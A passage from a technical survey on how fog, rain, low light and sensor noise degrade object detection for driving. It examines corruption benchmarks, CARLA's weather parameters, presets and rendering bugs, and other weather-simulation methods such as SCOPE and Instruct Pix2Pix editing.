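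| Light | Electrons per pixel from the horizon | Difference ÷ noise, clear air | Difference ÷ noise, 50 m of fog | Range in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full daylight | 8,000 | 78 | 17 | 92 m |
| One-tenth | 800 | 25 | 5.5 | 53 m |
| One-hundredth | 80 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 13 m |

In daytime fog, the car at 50 m is well above the noise. In low light without fog, it still exceeds the threshold of 5. With both fog and low light, it falls below the threshold, although the visual range is 100 m in every row.

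Heavy cloud can cut daylight to about a tenth, and dusk cuts it much further. A camera first responds with a longer exposure, which can fully make up for cloud if the daytime exposure was short. Once motion blur rules out a longer exposure, the camera can only raise the gain, which doesn't change the ratios in the table. At night, fog lit by the car's headlamps also adds noise.

Detectors do perform much worse at night in practice. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* tested five detectors trained only on clear daytime images, and all of them lost between 50% and 63% of their mAP on real night images, so the 58% loss for YOLOv8n was typical. For YOLO11m, pedestrian recall fell from 55% to 36% while precision stayed at about 75%, so the main change was more misses. Noise is only one possible cause, because the night images also contain glare and lit lamps that the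 detectors never saw in training, and they come from a different dataset. Pais and colleagues found that their detector coped fairly well with very few electrons at a suitable gain, which suggests that distribution shift explains a good part of such losses.

### Restoring contrast restores the noise too

Fog removal magnifies sensor noise just as it magnifies rounding errors, because it divides the whole pixel difference, including noise, by the transmission t. In the worked example, a car 100 m away differs from the horizon by 10 levels, with a noise of 2 levels. With t at 0.05, a perfect restoration returns the difference to 200 levels but also raises the noise to 40, so the ratio of difference to noise stays at 5.

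The restored car can still be easier to detect for a detector trained on clear images, because its contrast is closer to that of its training images. But restoring contrast can't recover an object that was already lost in the noise. For a car 150 m away, the restored difference would again be 200 levels, but with noise of 180 levels.

Many programs limit noise amplification by never dividing by less than some small number. *Multi-Scale Single Image Dehazing Using Laplacian and Gaussian Pyramids* (2021) gives 0.1 as a typical floor. This caps the amplification at tenfold, but an object with t = 0.05 regains only half of its contrast. Noise in the sky, where t is almost zero, is still amplified tenfold.

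Smoothing the noise away first is also risky. Lee and colleagues explain that fog makes textured areas look flat, so software that measures noise in supposedly flat areas tends to overestimate it and then smooths too strongly. This could erase a faint, distant car. The step that fills in the missing colours at each pixel can also treat a weak edge as a flat surface, and fog removal then magnifies the error. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues fill in the colours and remove the fog in one calculation on the raw data.

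A laboratory test shows a limit of this kind even when the distances are known. *Deep learning for dehazing* (2018) reproduces work by El Khoury and colleagues, who photographed colour charts at measured distances in real haze and calculated the transmission from those distances. In the denser haze, the calculation could no longer restore the furthest chart. Either noise and rounding or scattering that Koschmieder's law leaves out would explain this.

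### Benchmarks with five levels of severity

Most published results on noise come from benchmarks that artificially damage ordinary photographs. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) established this approach by adapting 15 kinds of damage from an image-classification benchmark. They fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression). Each kind has severity levels from 1 to 5, and the main score is the average over all 75 combinations. Detectors must not train on any of the 15 kinds, so the benchmark measures how well they handle unfamiliar damage.

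Faster R-CNN fell from 36.3 to 18.2 AP on COCO-C, and from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes-C, whose street scenes contain many small objects. Neither average measures performance in bad weather on the road, because the weather group covers snow, frost, fog and changed brightness but not rain, and COCO's photographs lack the distance data needed to calculate realistic fog.

Newer detectors still lose about half their score on COCO-C. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that the score of YOLOv8s, a small detector, falls from 46.1 on clean images to 25.5 on corrupted ones. The paper's own training method raises the corrupted-image score only to 27.0 and lowers the clean-image score by 1.1 points. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the mAP of three YOLO models and RT-DETR, a detector with a different architecture, fell steadily as the corruption became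 more severe.

Results for noise alone are worse at the highest severity. *OD-VIRAT* (2025) added Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve, to surveillance images. At severity 5, RetinaNet's mAP fell to about a third of its original value and DETR's to below 10%.

Noise can add correct detections as well as remove them. *Differences in Detection* (2026) compared the individual boxes from one detector before and after adding Gaussian noise of severity 3 to the images. The detector performed much worse overall, but it also found some objects that it had missed in the clean images. One likely reason is that noise raises some confidence scores and lowers others, so an object just below the threshold sometimes rises above it.

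Small objects probably suffer most because they have fewer pixels to pool. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) found that objects of at most 32 × 32 pixels lost a larger share of their score than those of at least 96 × 96. But their published curve is for pixelation, and they use "noise" for almost any image damage, including motion blur and air turbulence.

The severity levels have no physical unit. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each level changes COCO images. The table gives PSNR (lower is worse) and LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's features (higher means a larger difference).

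| Effect | PSNR at levels 1, 3 and 5 (dB) | LPIPS at levels 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3, 15.8, 10.6 | 0.33, 0.51, 0.66 |
| Fog | 13.9, 12.3, 11.8 | 0.21, 0.31, 0.40 |

At level 1, fog degrades the image much more than noise does by PSNR, but less by LPIPS. Noise and fog at the same severity level are therefore not necessarily equally bad. The amount of noise at a given level also varies between toolkits. A second toolkit's "white noise" at level 5 has a PSNR of 20.5 dB, which is milder than the table's Gaussian noise at level 2.

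### Added noise and the noise of a real camera

A typical benchmark adds independent Gaussian noise of the same strength to each pixel of a processed image. In raw data, real noise is nearly independent between pixels, but its strength depends on brightness. The image processor then changes the noise, for example by spreading each pixel's error to the pixels around it when it fills in missing colours. *A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) concludes that independent random values can adequately imitate noise in raw images but not in processed ones. *NM-FlowGAN* (2023) finds that noise in processed smartphone photographs depends on brightness, image structure and neighbouring pixels, and varies with the camera and ISO setting.

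The difference between independent noise and noise shared by neighbouring pixels matters when a detector shrinks the image. Halving the width and height averages each block of four pixels, which halves independent noise. Shared noise remains as faint blotches, which can look more like small objects than fine grain does.

The amounts of noise differ even more. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) estimated the noise in its real camera images, after processing and downsizing, at less than half a brightness level. The PSNR values from Becker and colleagues imply typical errors of about 20 levels out of 255 for Gaussian noise at severity 1 and 75 at severity 5. Noise of 20 levels would cut the range in the worked example from 100 m to 23 m. Severe noise is possible, since a camera at high gain at night is much noisier than one in good light, but even the mildest benchmark level is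 far noisier than an ordinary daytime picture.

Pais and colleagues use a more realistic method, adding the noise to the raw data, measured in electrons. A simulator can then pass the result through the same processing steps as the real camera. The choice of noise method also affects training. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) trained copies of the small detector YOLO11n on darkened images with different kinds of artificial noise, then tested them on real photographs taken at a very high ISO setting. The copy trained with noise modelled on real low-light footage had the highest precision.

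## How CARLA draws fog and rain

Researchers often use a driving simulator to repeat a scene while changing only the weather. A common choice is CARLA, the open-source simulator behind FogDrive. It draws virtual towns with Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, and lets the user add vehicles, pedestrians and sensors. Most published studies used CARLA releases built on Unreal Engine 4 (UE4). The developers have since been moving the simulator to Unreal Engine 5 (UE5) and have rewritten much of its weather code, so results from one version may not carry over to the other.

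### Fourteen weather settings

The UE4 file CARLA's *WeatherParameters.h* defines 14 weather settings.

| Setting | Range | Default | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudiness | 0 to 100 | 0 | Cloud cover and sunlight |
| Precipitation | 0 to 100 | 0 | Falling rain and drops on the lens |
| Precipitation deposits | 0 to 100 | 0 | Water lying on the road |
| Wetness | 0 to 100 | 0 | Wet-looking surfaces |
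| Wind intensity | 0 to 100 | 0.35 | Slant of the rain, movement of plants |
| Fog density | 0 to 100 | 0 | Thickness of the fog |
| Fog distance | 0 upwards | 0 | Distance at which the fog begins |
| Fog falloff | 0 upwards | 0.2 | How fast the fog thins with height |
| Scattering intensity | 0 to 100 | 0 | Light scattered by the fog |
| Mie scattering scale | 0 to 5 | 0 | Haze from larger particles |
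| Rayleigh scattering scale | 0 to 2 | 0.0331 | Scattering by air molecules |
| Dust storm | 0 to 100 | 0 | Airborne dust |
| Sun azimuth | 0 to 360° | 0° | Compass direction of the sun |
| Sun altitude | −90 to 90° | 75° | Height of the sun above the horizon |

The UE5 version of CARLA keeps the same settings and defaults. Only the sun angles and the fog distance, which is in metres, have physical units, so a precipitation of 50 does not mean 50 mm/h, and a fog density of 50 does not correspond to any stated visual range.

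In the UE5 version, the weather seems to affect only cameras. The code attaches falling rain and lens drops to cameras alone, and CARLA's index of the functions that read each weather setting lists none for radar or laser scanners. That index is incomplete, however, since it omits the function that sets the fog. If the weather doesn't affect the other sensors, a system that combines a camera with a laser scanner will look more robust in simulated fog than it would be in real fog, which also scatters the scanner's light.

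### How a setting becomes fog

Unreal Engine has a built-in effect called exponential height fog. Its density is the same everywhere at a given height and falls exponentially with altitude, so it can't place a bank of fog between two cars on a level road. In CARLA's *Weather.cpp*, the UE5 file that turns the settings into light, fog and rain, three lines control this effect:

- The first multiplies fog density by 0.001 and passes the result to the engine, so a setting of 100 becomes an engine density of 0.1.
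- The second multiplies fog distance by 100 to convert metres into the engine's centimetres.
- The third removes the distance limit beyond which the engine would draw no fog.

None of these lines uses fog falloff. An older routine runs just before them and may apply it.

The developers call the maximum of 0.1 "too thin for a heavy-rain veil" in a comment beside the multiplier. The formula Halder and colleagues used gives a veil in 50 mm/h rain that is much thinner than FogDrive's light fog. If the developers had a similar veil in mind, CARLA's densest UE5 fog would be thinner than the lightest fog in FogDrive. The comment is only a hint about the fog's density, though, because the developers seem to have judged the fog by comparing it with video footage.

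The older routine divided fog density by 100, so a setting of 50 gave an engine density of 0.5. The new code gives 0.05. Two studies that both report "fog density 50" may therefore have used engine densities that differ tenfold. Users can also change the multiplier.

CARLA's weather files don't convert fog density into an extinction coefficient β or a visual range, but a user can measure β in the rendered images. One way is to render a black panel and a white panel, side by side and level with the camera, with and without fog. The fog multiplies the difference in brightness between the panels by the transmission t.

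Suppose the difference falls to 50% of its clear-air value when the panels are 40 m away and to 20% when they are 80 m away. The extra 40 m of fog caused the change from 50% to 20%, so

β = ln(0.50/0.20) / 40 m ≈ 0.023 per metre

This corresponds to a visual range of about 130 m. Measuring at two distances also shows where the fog starts. At this β, only about 30 m of fog reduces transmission to 50%, so the first 10 m in front of the camera must be clear.

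The measurement needs a fixed exposure and pixel values proportional to light, because otherwise the camera's adjustments also change the difference between the panels. Panwar and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their own fog to the finished frames.

### What the precipitation setting changes

Real rain affects an image through falling streaks, the rain veil, lens drops and wet surfaces. In the UE5 version, the precipitation setting controls the streaks and lens drops together, and can also change the sky. The veil and most of the wetness depend on other settings.

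CARLA draws falling rain as moving particles, in a separate box for each camera. The box reaches 40 m ahead of the camera, 10 m behind it and 20 m to either side, and turns with the camera. The particles are visible only to that camera, so adding a second camera to the car does not make the rain look heavier in the first camera's images.

CARLA's precipitation setting controls the number of rain particles but not their fall speed, which stays at 10 metres per second, faster than a real 2 mm drop falls. The setting can't represent the difference between a shower of many small drops and one of a few large drops.

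The code also fixes the opacity parameter of the streaks at 0.65. If the parameter equals the opacity in the final image, CARLA's streaks are about nine times as opaque as those of real 2 mm drops in a 5-millisecond exposure. Their opacity would be the same at any shutter speed, since the rain code does not use the camera's exposure time. A detector might then fail because of bold white lines that few real cameras would record.

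CARLA draws no rain particles more than 40 m ahead of the camera. Light from a car 100 m away therefore passes through only 40 m of rain in the simulation, compared with 100 m on a real road. To add haze over the whole distance, a user has to raise the fog density separately.

Whenever precipitation is above zero, CARLA adds a layer of raindrops on the lens to every camera image after the engine has drawn the scene. No weather setting removes this layer while keeping the falling rain, so the weather settings alone can't produce rain in front of a cleaner lens, as Sabry and colleagues did with an air curtain. They also can't produce a wet lens without rain. On a real wet road, spray from other vehicles can cover a lens after the rain has stopped, but in CARLA the layer disappears when precipitation returns to zero.

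The look of wet surfaces depends mainly on the wetness and precipitation deposits settings. Raising precipitation to 100 raises neither, so a user can make heavy rain fall on a road with zero wetness. This is useful for isolating the falling rain, but it doesn't look like a real storm that has lasted more than a few minutes.

Precipitation changes the sky in CARLA only when cloudiness is above 80. The developers noted that the sky in real rain footage is mid-grey, darker than under a dry overcast. At full cloudiness and full precipitation, the code cuts the clouds' own glow to a quarter and triples a separate source of ambient light, so the sky darkens while the ground stays lit. Two tests that both raise precipitation from 0 to 100 can therefore change the lighting differently if they hold cloudiness at different values.

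Cloudiness has a much larger effect on the light. Direct sunlight falls from about 100,000 lux under a clear sky to about 41,000 lux at a cloudiness of 60 and 1,200 lux at 100. At 100, the sharp shadow under each car, which detectors use as a cue, almost disappears.

The dust storm setting works much like the lens rain, by adding another layer to the camera image.

### Presets that mix causes

CARLA supplies named presets, such as ClearNoon and HardRainNight, that set all 14 values at once, so many users never set them one by one. The table gives the main values for nine presets. Docs.rs' *carla 0.14.1*, which documents a library for controlling CARLA from the Rust programming language, lists the order in which each preset stores its values.

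| Preset | Cloudiness | Precipitation | Deposits | Wetness | Wind | Fog density | Fog distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearNoon | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.75 |
| WetNoon | 5 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0.75 |
| MidRainyNoon | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 3 | 0.75 |
| HardRainNoon | 100 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 7 | 0.75 |
| ClearNight | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 75 |
| WetCloudyNight | 60 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 60 | 0.75 |
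| MidRainyNight | 80 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 0.75 |
| HardRainNight | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.75 |
| DustStorm | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 0.75 |

The sun stands at 45° in the noon presets and in DustStorm, and directly below the ground, at −90°, in the night presets.

Every night preset, including ClearNight, has a fog density of at least 60, while ClearNoon has 2. A researcher who compares ClearNoon with ClearNight to see how darkness affects a detector also raises fog density thirtyfold. If recall falls, the cause might be the darkness, the fog or both.

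CARLA's heavy-rain presets for day and night also differ in more than lighting. Precipitation is 100 in both, but fog density rises from 7 in HardRainNoon to 100 in HardRainNight, and wetness rises from 0 to 100. Someone comparing detection results between the two could easily conclude that rain is more harmful at night, even if the extra fog caused most of the difference.

WetCloudyNight has no rain, but its fog density is 60, the same as MidRainyNight's. This fog could cause a detector to miss distant cars, although the preset's name doesn't indicate fog. ClearNight also has a fog density of 60, but its fog starts 75 m from the camera, whereas WetCloudyNight's starts at 0.75 m. In the current UE5 code, a pedestrian 50 m away is therefore in clear air in ClearNight but behind about 49 m of fog in WetCloudyNight.

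Changing the preset from ClearNoon to HardRainNoon alters five weather values in the table: cloudiness, precipitation, deposits, wind and fog density. The change adds rain streaks and drops on the lens, puts water on the road, removes nearly all direct sunlight and thickens the fog a little. The loss of recall between the two presets therefore measures the combined effect of these changes as CARLA models them, not the effect of falling rain alone.

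The presets also set wetness inconsistently. WetNoon and HardRainNoon have a wetness of zero and depend on deposits to make the road look wet, while the corresponding night presets use both settings. The designers may have tuned each preset by eye, which would be reasonable for making varied training images, but the inconsistency makes the presets poor controls for an experiment.

Parameter sweeps in CARLA that change one setting at a time remove most of this mixing, but some remains because the precipitation setting changes both the rain streaks and the drops on the lens.

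### Faults that could pass for weather effects

The UE5 developers left comments in CARLA's weather code describing faults they had found and fixed. Several of these faults could have changed a detector's score without producing an error message.

| Fault | Result in the image |
|---|---|
| The routine that moves the rain never ran | No box of rain followed the cameras |
| The rain box did not turn with the camera | Rain fell on only one side of the view |
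| The engine received metres as centimetres | Fog began right at the camera |
| Fog stopped at 1 km | Distant buildings looked crisp behind a foggy middle ground |
| The code divided wetness by 100 twice | A wetness of 90 acted like 0.9, so surfaces looked dry |
| Someone renamed a variable | Precipitation and wetness effects stopped updating |
| Light from the sky was off by day | Everything in shadow was pitch black |
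| The moon's light was off | Nights were pitch black |

The rain fault could have been especially misleading for a study of streaks. The particles and the lens layer have separate code, so an image at precipitation 100 might have had drops on the lens but little or no rain in the air. The study could then have concluded that a detector handled streaks well when the images contained few or none.

Because of the error in fog distance, the engine read ClearNight's fog start of 75 m as 75 cm. A pedestrian 50 m away therefore appeared behind 49 m of fog instead of none.

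Another rendering fault made direct sunlight switch off and on again in single frames when the sun was low and moving. The developers counted this in 12 of 120 frames in one town, and in none after the fix. If a detector loses a car in one of those frames, the result looks like the flicker that detectors produce on their own, but the renderer caused it.

The layer that draws raindrops on the lens could also remain in clear-weather images, because removing it from the list of active effects did not remove it from cameras that already had it. The code now removes leftover layers from every camera when the rain stops. Without that step, a script that recorded a rainy scene and then a clear one could have kept drops on the lens in both, making rain look less harmful than it was.

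These comments concern the UE5 branch, and at least some of the faults arose during the move to UE5. The developers say that several chains of instructions in the weather system lost their connections when others reworked CARLA's content for the new engine. They also trace the moon and street lamp faults to a setting saved in the UE4 era, which UE4 ignored and UE5 applies, so the same file would have produced working lights in UE4 and dark ones in UE5. It is unclear from the comments whether UE4 releases also had the faults in fog distance and the double division of wetness. A UE5 bug is no reason to dismiss a paper that used UE4, but readers can't assume that the paper's weather worked as labelled. Looking at a few sample frames would catch most of these faults.

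### The simulated camera

The virtual camera's settings also affect what a detector receives. CARLA's *Sensors reference* gives a default image of 800 × 600 pixels with a 90° horizontal field of view. The focal length is then 400 / tan 45° = 400 pixels, so a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 50 m away is 14 pixels tall in the image, compared with 18 in FogDrive. The cameras also have settings for lens distortion.

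An early edition of CARLA's *Cameras and sensors* lists six optional effects that make the picture look more like a photograph. They darken the corners, add grain, spread a glow around bright lights, adjust the exposure automatically, draw lens flares and blur objects that are out of focus. The documentation describes the grain only as "a bit of noise" and gives no amount in electrons or brightness levels.

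CSDN's *CARLA传感器详细文档介绍+python实例(持续更新ing)*, an unofficial guide in Chinese, gives the colour camera's defaults as ISO 100, a shutter speed of 1/200 second and a lens opening of f/1.4. Despite these camera-like settings, the renderer does not simulate photon counts, so a rendered street gets darker at dusk without the extra shot noise of a real image. To study fog at dusk, a researcher would have to convert the rendered brightness to electrons and add shot noise and read noise, much as Pais and colleagues did with real raw photographs.

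Automatic exposure also makes it harder to isolate the effect of fog. If a researcher renders the same scene with and without fog, the fog brightens the dark parts of the image, the camera lowers its exposure in response, and every pixel changes, including those of a nearby car that the fog barely touches. The two images then differ in exposure as well as fog. Fixing the exposure solves this but leaves out an adjustment that real cameras make, so a study could report results with both fixed and automatic exposure.

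In the UE5 version, the default exposure can adapt over a range of two stops, a factor of four in brightness. Direct sunlight in HardRainNoon is about an eightieth as bright as in ClearNoon, though skylight makes up part of the difference. The camera may therefore be unable to compensate fully, and some of the drop in a detector's score in "hard rain" could come from a dark image. A real camera has a much wider range of exposure times and gains.

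Lighting takes time to catch up with a change in weather or time of day, because Unreal Engine spreads its lighting calculations over many frames to save work. When CARLA's UE5 developers jumped from day to night, the town stayed lit as if by day for more than 20 seconds, with the nearest street changing first and the far buildings last. They added a faster update that cuts the delay to about 6 seconds, but it starts only if the sun moves by more than 5° or cloudiness changes by more than 30 points in one step. A script that raises cloudiness in steps of 25 never triggers it, so a picture taken immediately after each step may still show some of the previous lighting.

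### What steps of 25% can show

Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, used CARLA to test whether fog affects the detection of some pedestrians more than others. They drove a car on autopilot through a virtual town and saved an image every 5 seconds, collecting about 1,000 images per experiment. In each experiment, every pedestrian was of the same type, and the fog stayed at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% intensity. They used the same random seeds throughout to keep the traffic nearly identical. They then ran DETR on the images without training it on CARLA.

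Detection generally got worse as the fog increased. Gender and skin tone made little difference in CARLA, but the detector found children less reliably than adults. The table gives the largest gap in average recall between any two pedestrian groups, in percentage points.

| Fog intensity | Largest gap by body size | Largest gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.45 | 4.71 |
| 25% | 7.85 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 5.14 | 2.42 |
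| 75% | 3.24 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 4.95 | 2.27 |

Pathiraja and colleagues conclude that the gaps shrink in denser fog, but this doesn't necessarily make the detector fairer. If fog hides most pedestrians of every size, recall falls towards zero for all of them, which leaves less room for a gap. The gaps also widened again at 100%, and each group contained only three pedestrian models, so one model with unusual clothing could affect the result.

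They also report that, close to the car, children were as easy to detect as adults. However, they sorted the detector's boxes into "closer", "midway" and "farther" by their area in the image. A child has a smaller box than an adult at the same distance, so a child 20 m away might fall into the same group as an adult 35 m away. If they used the same sorting to compare body sizes, they compared children and adults who looked about equally large, so similar scores would be expected. CARLA stores every pedestrian's true distance, so a repeat of the study could settle this by grouping pedestrians by distance.

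The percentages are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't give the visual range at each step, the CARLA version or which of the 14 settings the steps changed. "50% fog" could mean a fog density of 50 with the other settings fixed, or changes to several settings at once. The CARLA version was probably a UE4 release, given the paper's date.

Even in the simplest case, equal increases in fog density do not make detection harder by equal amounts. If β is proportional to the setting, the fog starts at the camera, and a fog density of 25 leaves an object 20 m away with 80% of its contrast, Koschmieder's law gives the remaining contrast at other settings and distances.

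| Fog density | Object at 20 m | Object at 40 m | Object at 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 50 | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 75 | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 100 | 41% | 17% | 3% |

For an object at 80 m, raising fog density from 0 to 25 removes 59 percentage points of contrast, while raising it from 75 to 100 removes only 4. At 20 m, the same two steps remove 20 and 10 points. The shape of a curve of recall against fog density therefore depends on how far away the test pedestrians are, even if the detector and the fog stay the same. The starting value of 80% is a guess, and a different one would shift the whole table.

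If only fog density changed, a study with such steps can still show that more of CARLA's fog lowers recall, and it can rank two detectors at the same setting in the same scenes. It can also reveal a weakness worth checking elsewhere, such as the low recall for children. It can't show that a detector works down to a visual range of 100 m, or that 50% fog is half as dangerous as 100% fog. Its 50% fog also can't be compared with the 50% fog in a study using another CARLA version, unless both studies measured β in their own images.

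Increasing the rain in steps supports even fewer conclusions, because CARLA's precipitation setting changes the streaks and the lens drops at the same time. Pathiraja and colleagues also tried cloudy and rainy conditions. They found that cloudiness in CARLA darkened the sky but raised the overall light in the scene, so they judged cloudiness less useful for their analysis. Someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that cloudy weather helps a detector find pedestrians.

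## Other weather simulations and how well they match real weather

CARLA's rain and fog settings have no physical units, so researchers can't set rain to 40 mm/h or visual range to 100 m to test a detector. Many therefore use CARLA for the streets and traffic but add the weather to the finished frames. Others add weather to real photographs, which requires no driving simulator.

### Four ways to make a bad-weather image

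| Method | What it gets right | What it leaves out | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-engine effects | Wet roads, reflections, changed sky and light | Measured fog density and drop sizes | Usually a percentage |
| Fog or rain computed from a depth map | Loss of contrast at each distance | Wet roads, softer daylight, halos | Metres of visual range, or mm/h |
| Image filter without depth | Drops, haze or blur across the picture | Any effect of distance | A severity level or a number of drops |
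| Generative editing | The general look of a wet or foggy street | Control over density, and reliable objects | A text prompt |

A game engine draws the weather as part of the scene. It stores the position of every surface and lamp, so it can make the road wet and reflect a headlamp in the right place. However, designers often tune these effects by eye, so a street that looks convincingly wet may not correspond to any known rainfall rate.

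FogDrive and most other physics-based fog datasets apply Koschmieder's law to a depth map, which holds the distance of every pixel. The rest of the picture stays as it was in clear weather. If the original was sunny, a nearby car keeps its sharp shadow, although thick fog would normally scatter the sunlight and remove the shadow. Objects may therefore be easier to detect in the simulated picture than in real fog of the same density.

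Fog filters that ignore depth reduce contrast equally for near and far objects. A filter that blends every pixel half and half with grey, for example, leaves every object with 50% of its contrast. In real fog with β = 0.03 per metre, a car at 10 m keeps 74% and a car at 100 m keeps 5%. The filter is accurate only for objects about 23 m away. It removes too much contrast from nearer objects and far too little from distant ones. Such filters are popular in corruption benchmarks because they are quick and work on any photograph.

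Generative editing redraws a picture with a neural network trained on many images. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing random noise step by step. The original photograph and a written instruction such as "Add dense fog to the image" guide each step. To simulate rain, they asked for heavy rain in one pass and then for raindrops on the lens in another.

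The user can also change a "guidance scale", which controls how strictly the model follows the instruction. Gurbindo and colleagues set it to 1.9 for fog. The scale has no unit, and two photographs edited with the same prompt may end up with different visual ranges.

The model also adds and deletes things by mistake, so Gurbindo and colleagues removed edited pictures with missing objects or extreme changes. They kept 2,981 of the 4,247 real photographs edited to show fog, discarding 30%. They discarded 19% of the rain pictures and only 3% of the night pictures. Fog is especially hard to check because when a distant car disappears, the model may have deleted it by mistake, or the fog may be hiding it as real fog would. Discarding every such picture removes some errors but may also remove the most realistic dense fog.

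### Adding rain and fog to CARLA's frames

In *SCOPE*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024) added their own rain and fog to CARLA's images. Their dataset has 17,600 frames from 44 traffic scenarios and is meant for vehicles that share their sensor data. They recorded each pixel's distance with CARLA's depth camera, then added rain of 10, 20 or 40 mm/h, or one of three densities of fog. Each scenario also has a sunny version.

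This gave them control that CARLA's own rain doesn't offer. Their program reconstructs the scene in 3D and draws streaks between the camera and the background. The length of each streak depends on the focal length, the lens opening and the shutter speed. A separate program places drops on the glass and traces light through them.

Gamerdinger and colleagues report that CARLA's rain and fog don't affect its simulated laser scanner, so they used other programs to add weather to the scanner's measurements.

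SCOPE's rain program can't wet the road, so SCOPE takes its wet surfaces from CARLA's weather. The "40 mm/h" in SCOPE describes only the streaks and drops, while a setting without a unit controls how wet the road is. The drop in a detector's performance between the sunny and rainy frames includes the effects of both.

SCOPE gives its fog levels in a physical unit, which helps only if the unit is right. The levels are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 per cubic micrometre. If these are numbers of droplets, even the lightest fog is impossible. It would have one droplet in every 100 cubic micrometres, but a droplet 10 micrometres wide has a volume of about 520 cubic micrometres, so the droplets would need about five times the space available.

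The unit is probably a misprint, with more than one plausible correction. The densest fog has a visual range of 60 m if the values are extinction coefficients per metre, or about 380 m if they are droplets per cubic millimetre and the droplets are 10 micrometres wide. Measuring the contrast in the published images would show which reading is right. The paper defines a benchmark for detectors but reports no detector results, so it doesn't show whether SCOPE's rain causes as many misses as real rain of the same rate.

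In *Challenges of YOLO-Series for Object Detection in Extremely Heavy Rain*, Kim, Jeon and Lim (2023) tested three YOLO models trained on COCO's everyday photographs. They drove a simulated car straight ahead for 20 seconds in CARLA, cut the video into 200 frames and drew rain over these frames at ten rates, from 10 to 100 mm/h. From no rain to 100 mm/h, AP for cars fell by 31% for YOLOv7x (from 0.669 to 0.460), 31% for YOLOv5x and 34% for YOLOv4.

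How far these losses apply to real rain depends on how Kim and colleagues turned a rain rate into a picture. They used the formula

R = 0.03N + 3.88

where R is the rain rate in mm/h and N is the number of drops drawn on the image. Rain of 10 mm/h gets about 200 drops and rain of 100 mm/h about 3,200. The formula comes from an earlier study of lane detection, which had real images at four rates between 10 and 30 mm/h. Every rate above 30 mm/h is therefore an extrapolation.

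To find the right number of drops, the earlier study drew between 10 and 5,000 of them on an image and compared the result with real rain. It kept the versions with an SSIM between 0.950 and 0.951 and a PSNR above 41.5 decibels. Both scores compare the two images position by position, but the simulated drops land in random places, so an image with the right number of drops can score worse than one with too few or none. A PSNR of 41.5 corresponds to a typical difference of about 2 brightness levels, so most of the similarity probably came from the shared background.

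The number of drops also seems to grow too fast with rain rate, increasing 16-fold when the rain rate increases tenfold. In the drop counts from GSRAIN, rain that was seven times as heavy had only about four times as many drops per cubic metre, because drops tend to be larger in heavier rain.

Because the method ignores distance, it also leaves out the rain veil, which at 100 mm/h should remove about half the contrast of a car 100 m away. The simulated drops might make up for this by hiding too much, but then the detector would miss cars because of exaggerated drops rather than lost contrast.

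The test scene was also small, with six cars, eight people, two bicycles and one motorcycle. The motorcycle's AP dropped almost to zero in the heaviest rain, but it appeared only ten times, too few to conclude much about motorcycles. Kim and colleagues checked their virtual scene by comparing clear CARLA frames with KITTI. On average, AP was 0.15 lower for cars and 0.18 higher for people, which they considered close enough. These gaps are nearly as large as the 0.21 that YOLOv7x lost on cars in the heaviest rain. The check also covered only clear weather, so it didn't test whether the rain was realistic.

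### Percentages and physical units

Other simulators have unitless settings like CARLA's. The reference page for *sim3d.environment.WeatherConfiguration*, a weather tool from MATLAB's maker, MathWorks, lists fog density and rain density from 0 to 100%. The rain setting controls falling rain, wet surfaces, puddles and ripples together, while a separate switch controls whether drops appear on the lens.

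CARLA ties the drops on the lens to the falling rain, so isolating them in an experiment is easier with MathWorks. The settings in monoDrive, another driving simulator, are also unitless, with rain from 0 to 100 and the maximum opacity of fog from 0 to 1. Its rain setting also weakens the laser scanner's signal. A rain setting of 50% means something different in each of the three programs.

OpenSCENARIO, a file format from the car industry standards body ASAM, describes traffic scenarios so that different simulators can run them. ASAM's *Class Weather* has separate entries for fog, precipitation, wind, sun and cloud, with temperature in kelvins and air pressure in pascals.

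ASAM's *Class Fog* requires only one value, the visual range in metres. An optional box confines the fog to part of the scene, so a scenario could put a bank of fog between two cars, which CARLA's height fog can't produce. But the definition gives no contrast threshold for visual range, so simulators that assume 5% and 2% would draw different fog from the same file.

ASAM's *Class Precipitation* specifies rain and snow by type and by intensity in mm/h. Older files used an intensity from 0 to 1, which ASAM has advised against since version 1.1. Related standards also use physical quantities. ASAM's *8.10 Environment actors* defines precipitation intensity as a speed, which can be measured in mm/h. Open Simulation Interface is a format for exchanging data between simulation programs, and its *EnvironmentalConditions::Precipitation Class Reference* classifies rain by rate. Light rain, for example,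 is 0.5 to 1.9 mm/h.

These units make the weather settings precise, but they don't ensure that the simulator reproduces them accurately. If a file sets the visual range to 100 m, the simulated fog will be right only if someone has measured how the simulator's fog affects contrast and adjusted it to match. The rain rate also doesn't specify drop sizes, and the weather entries don't cover drops on the lens.

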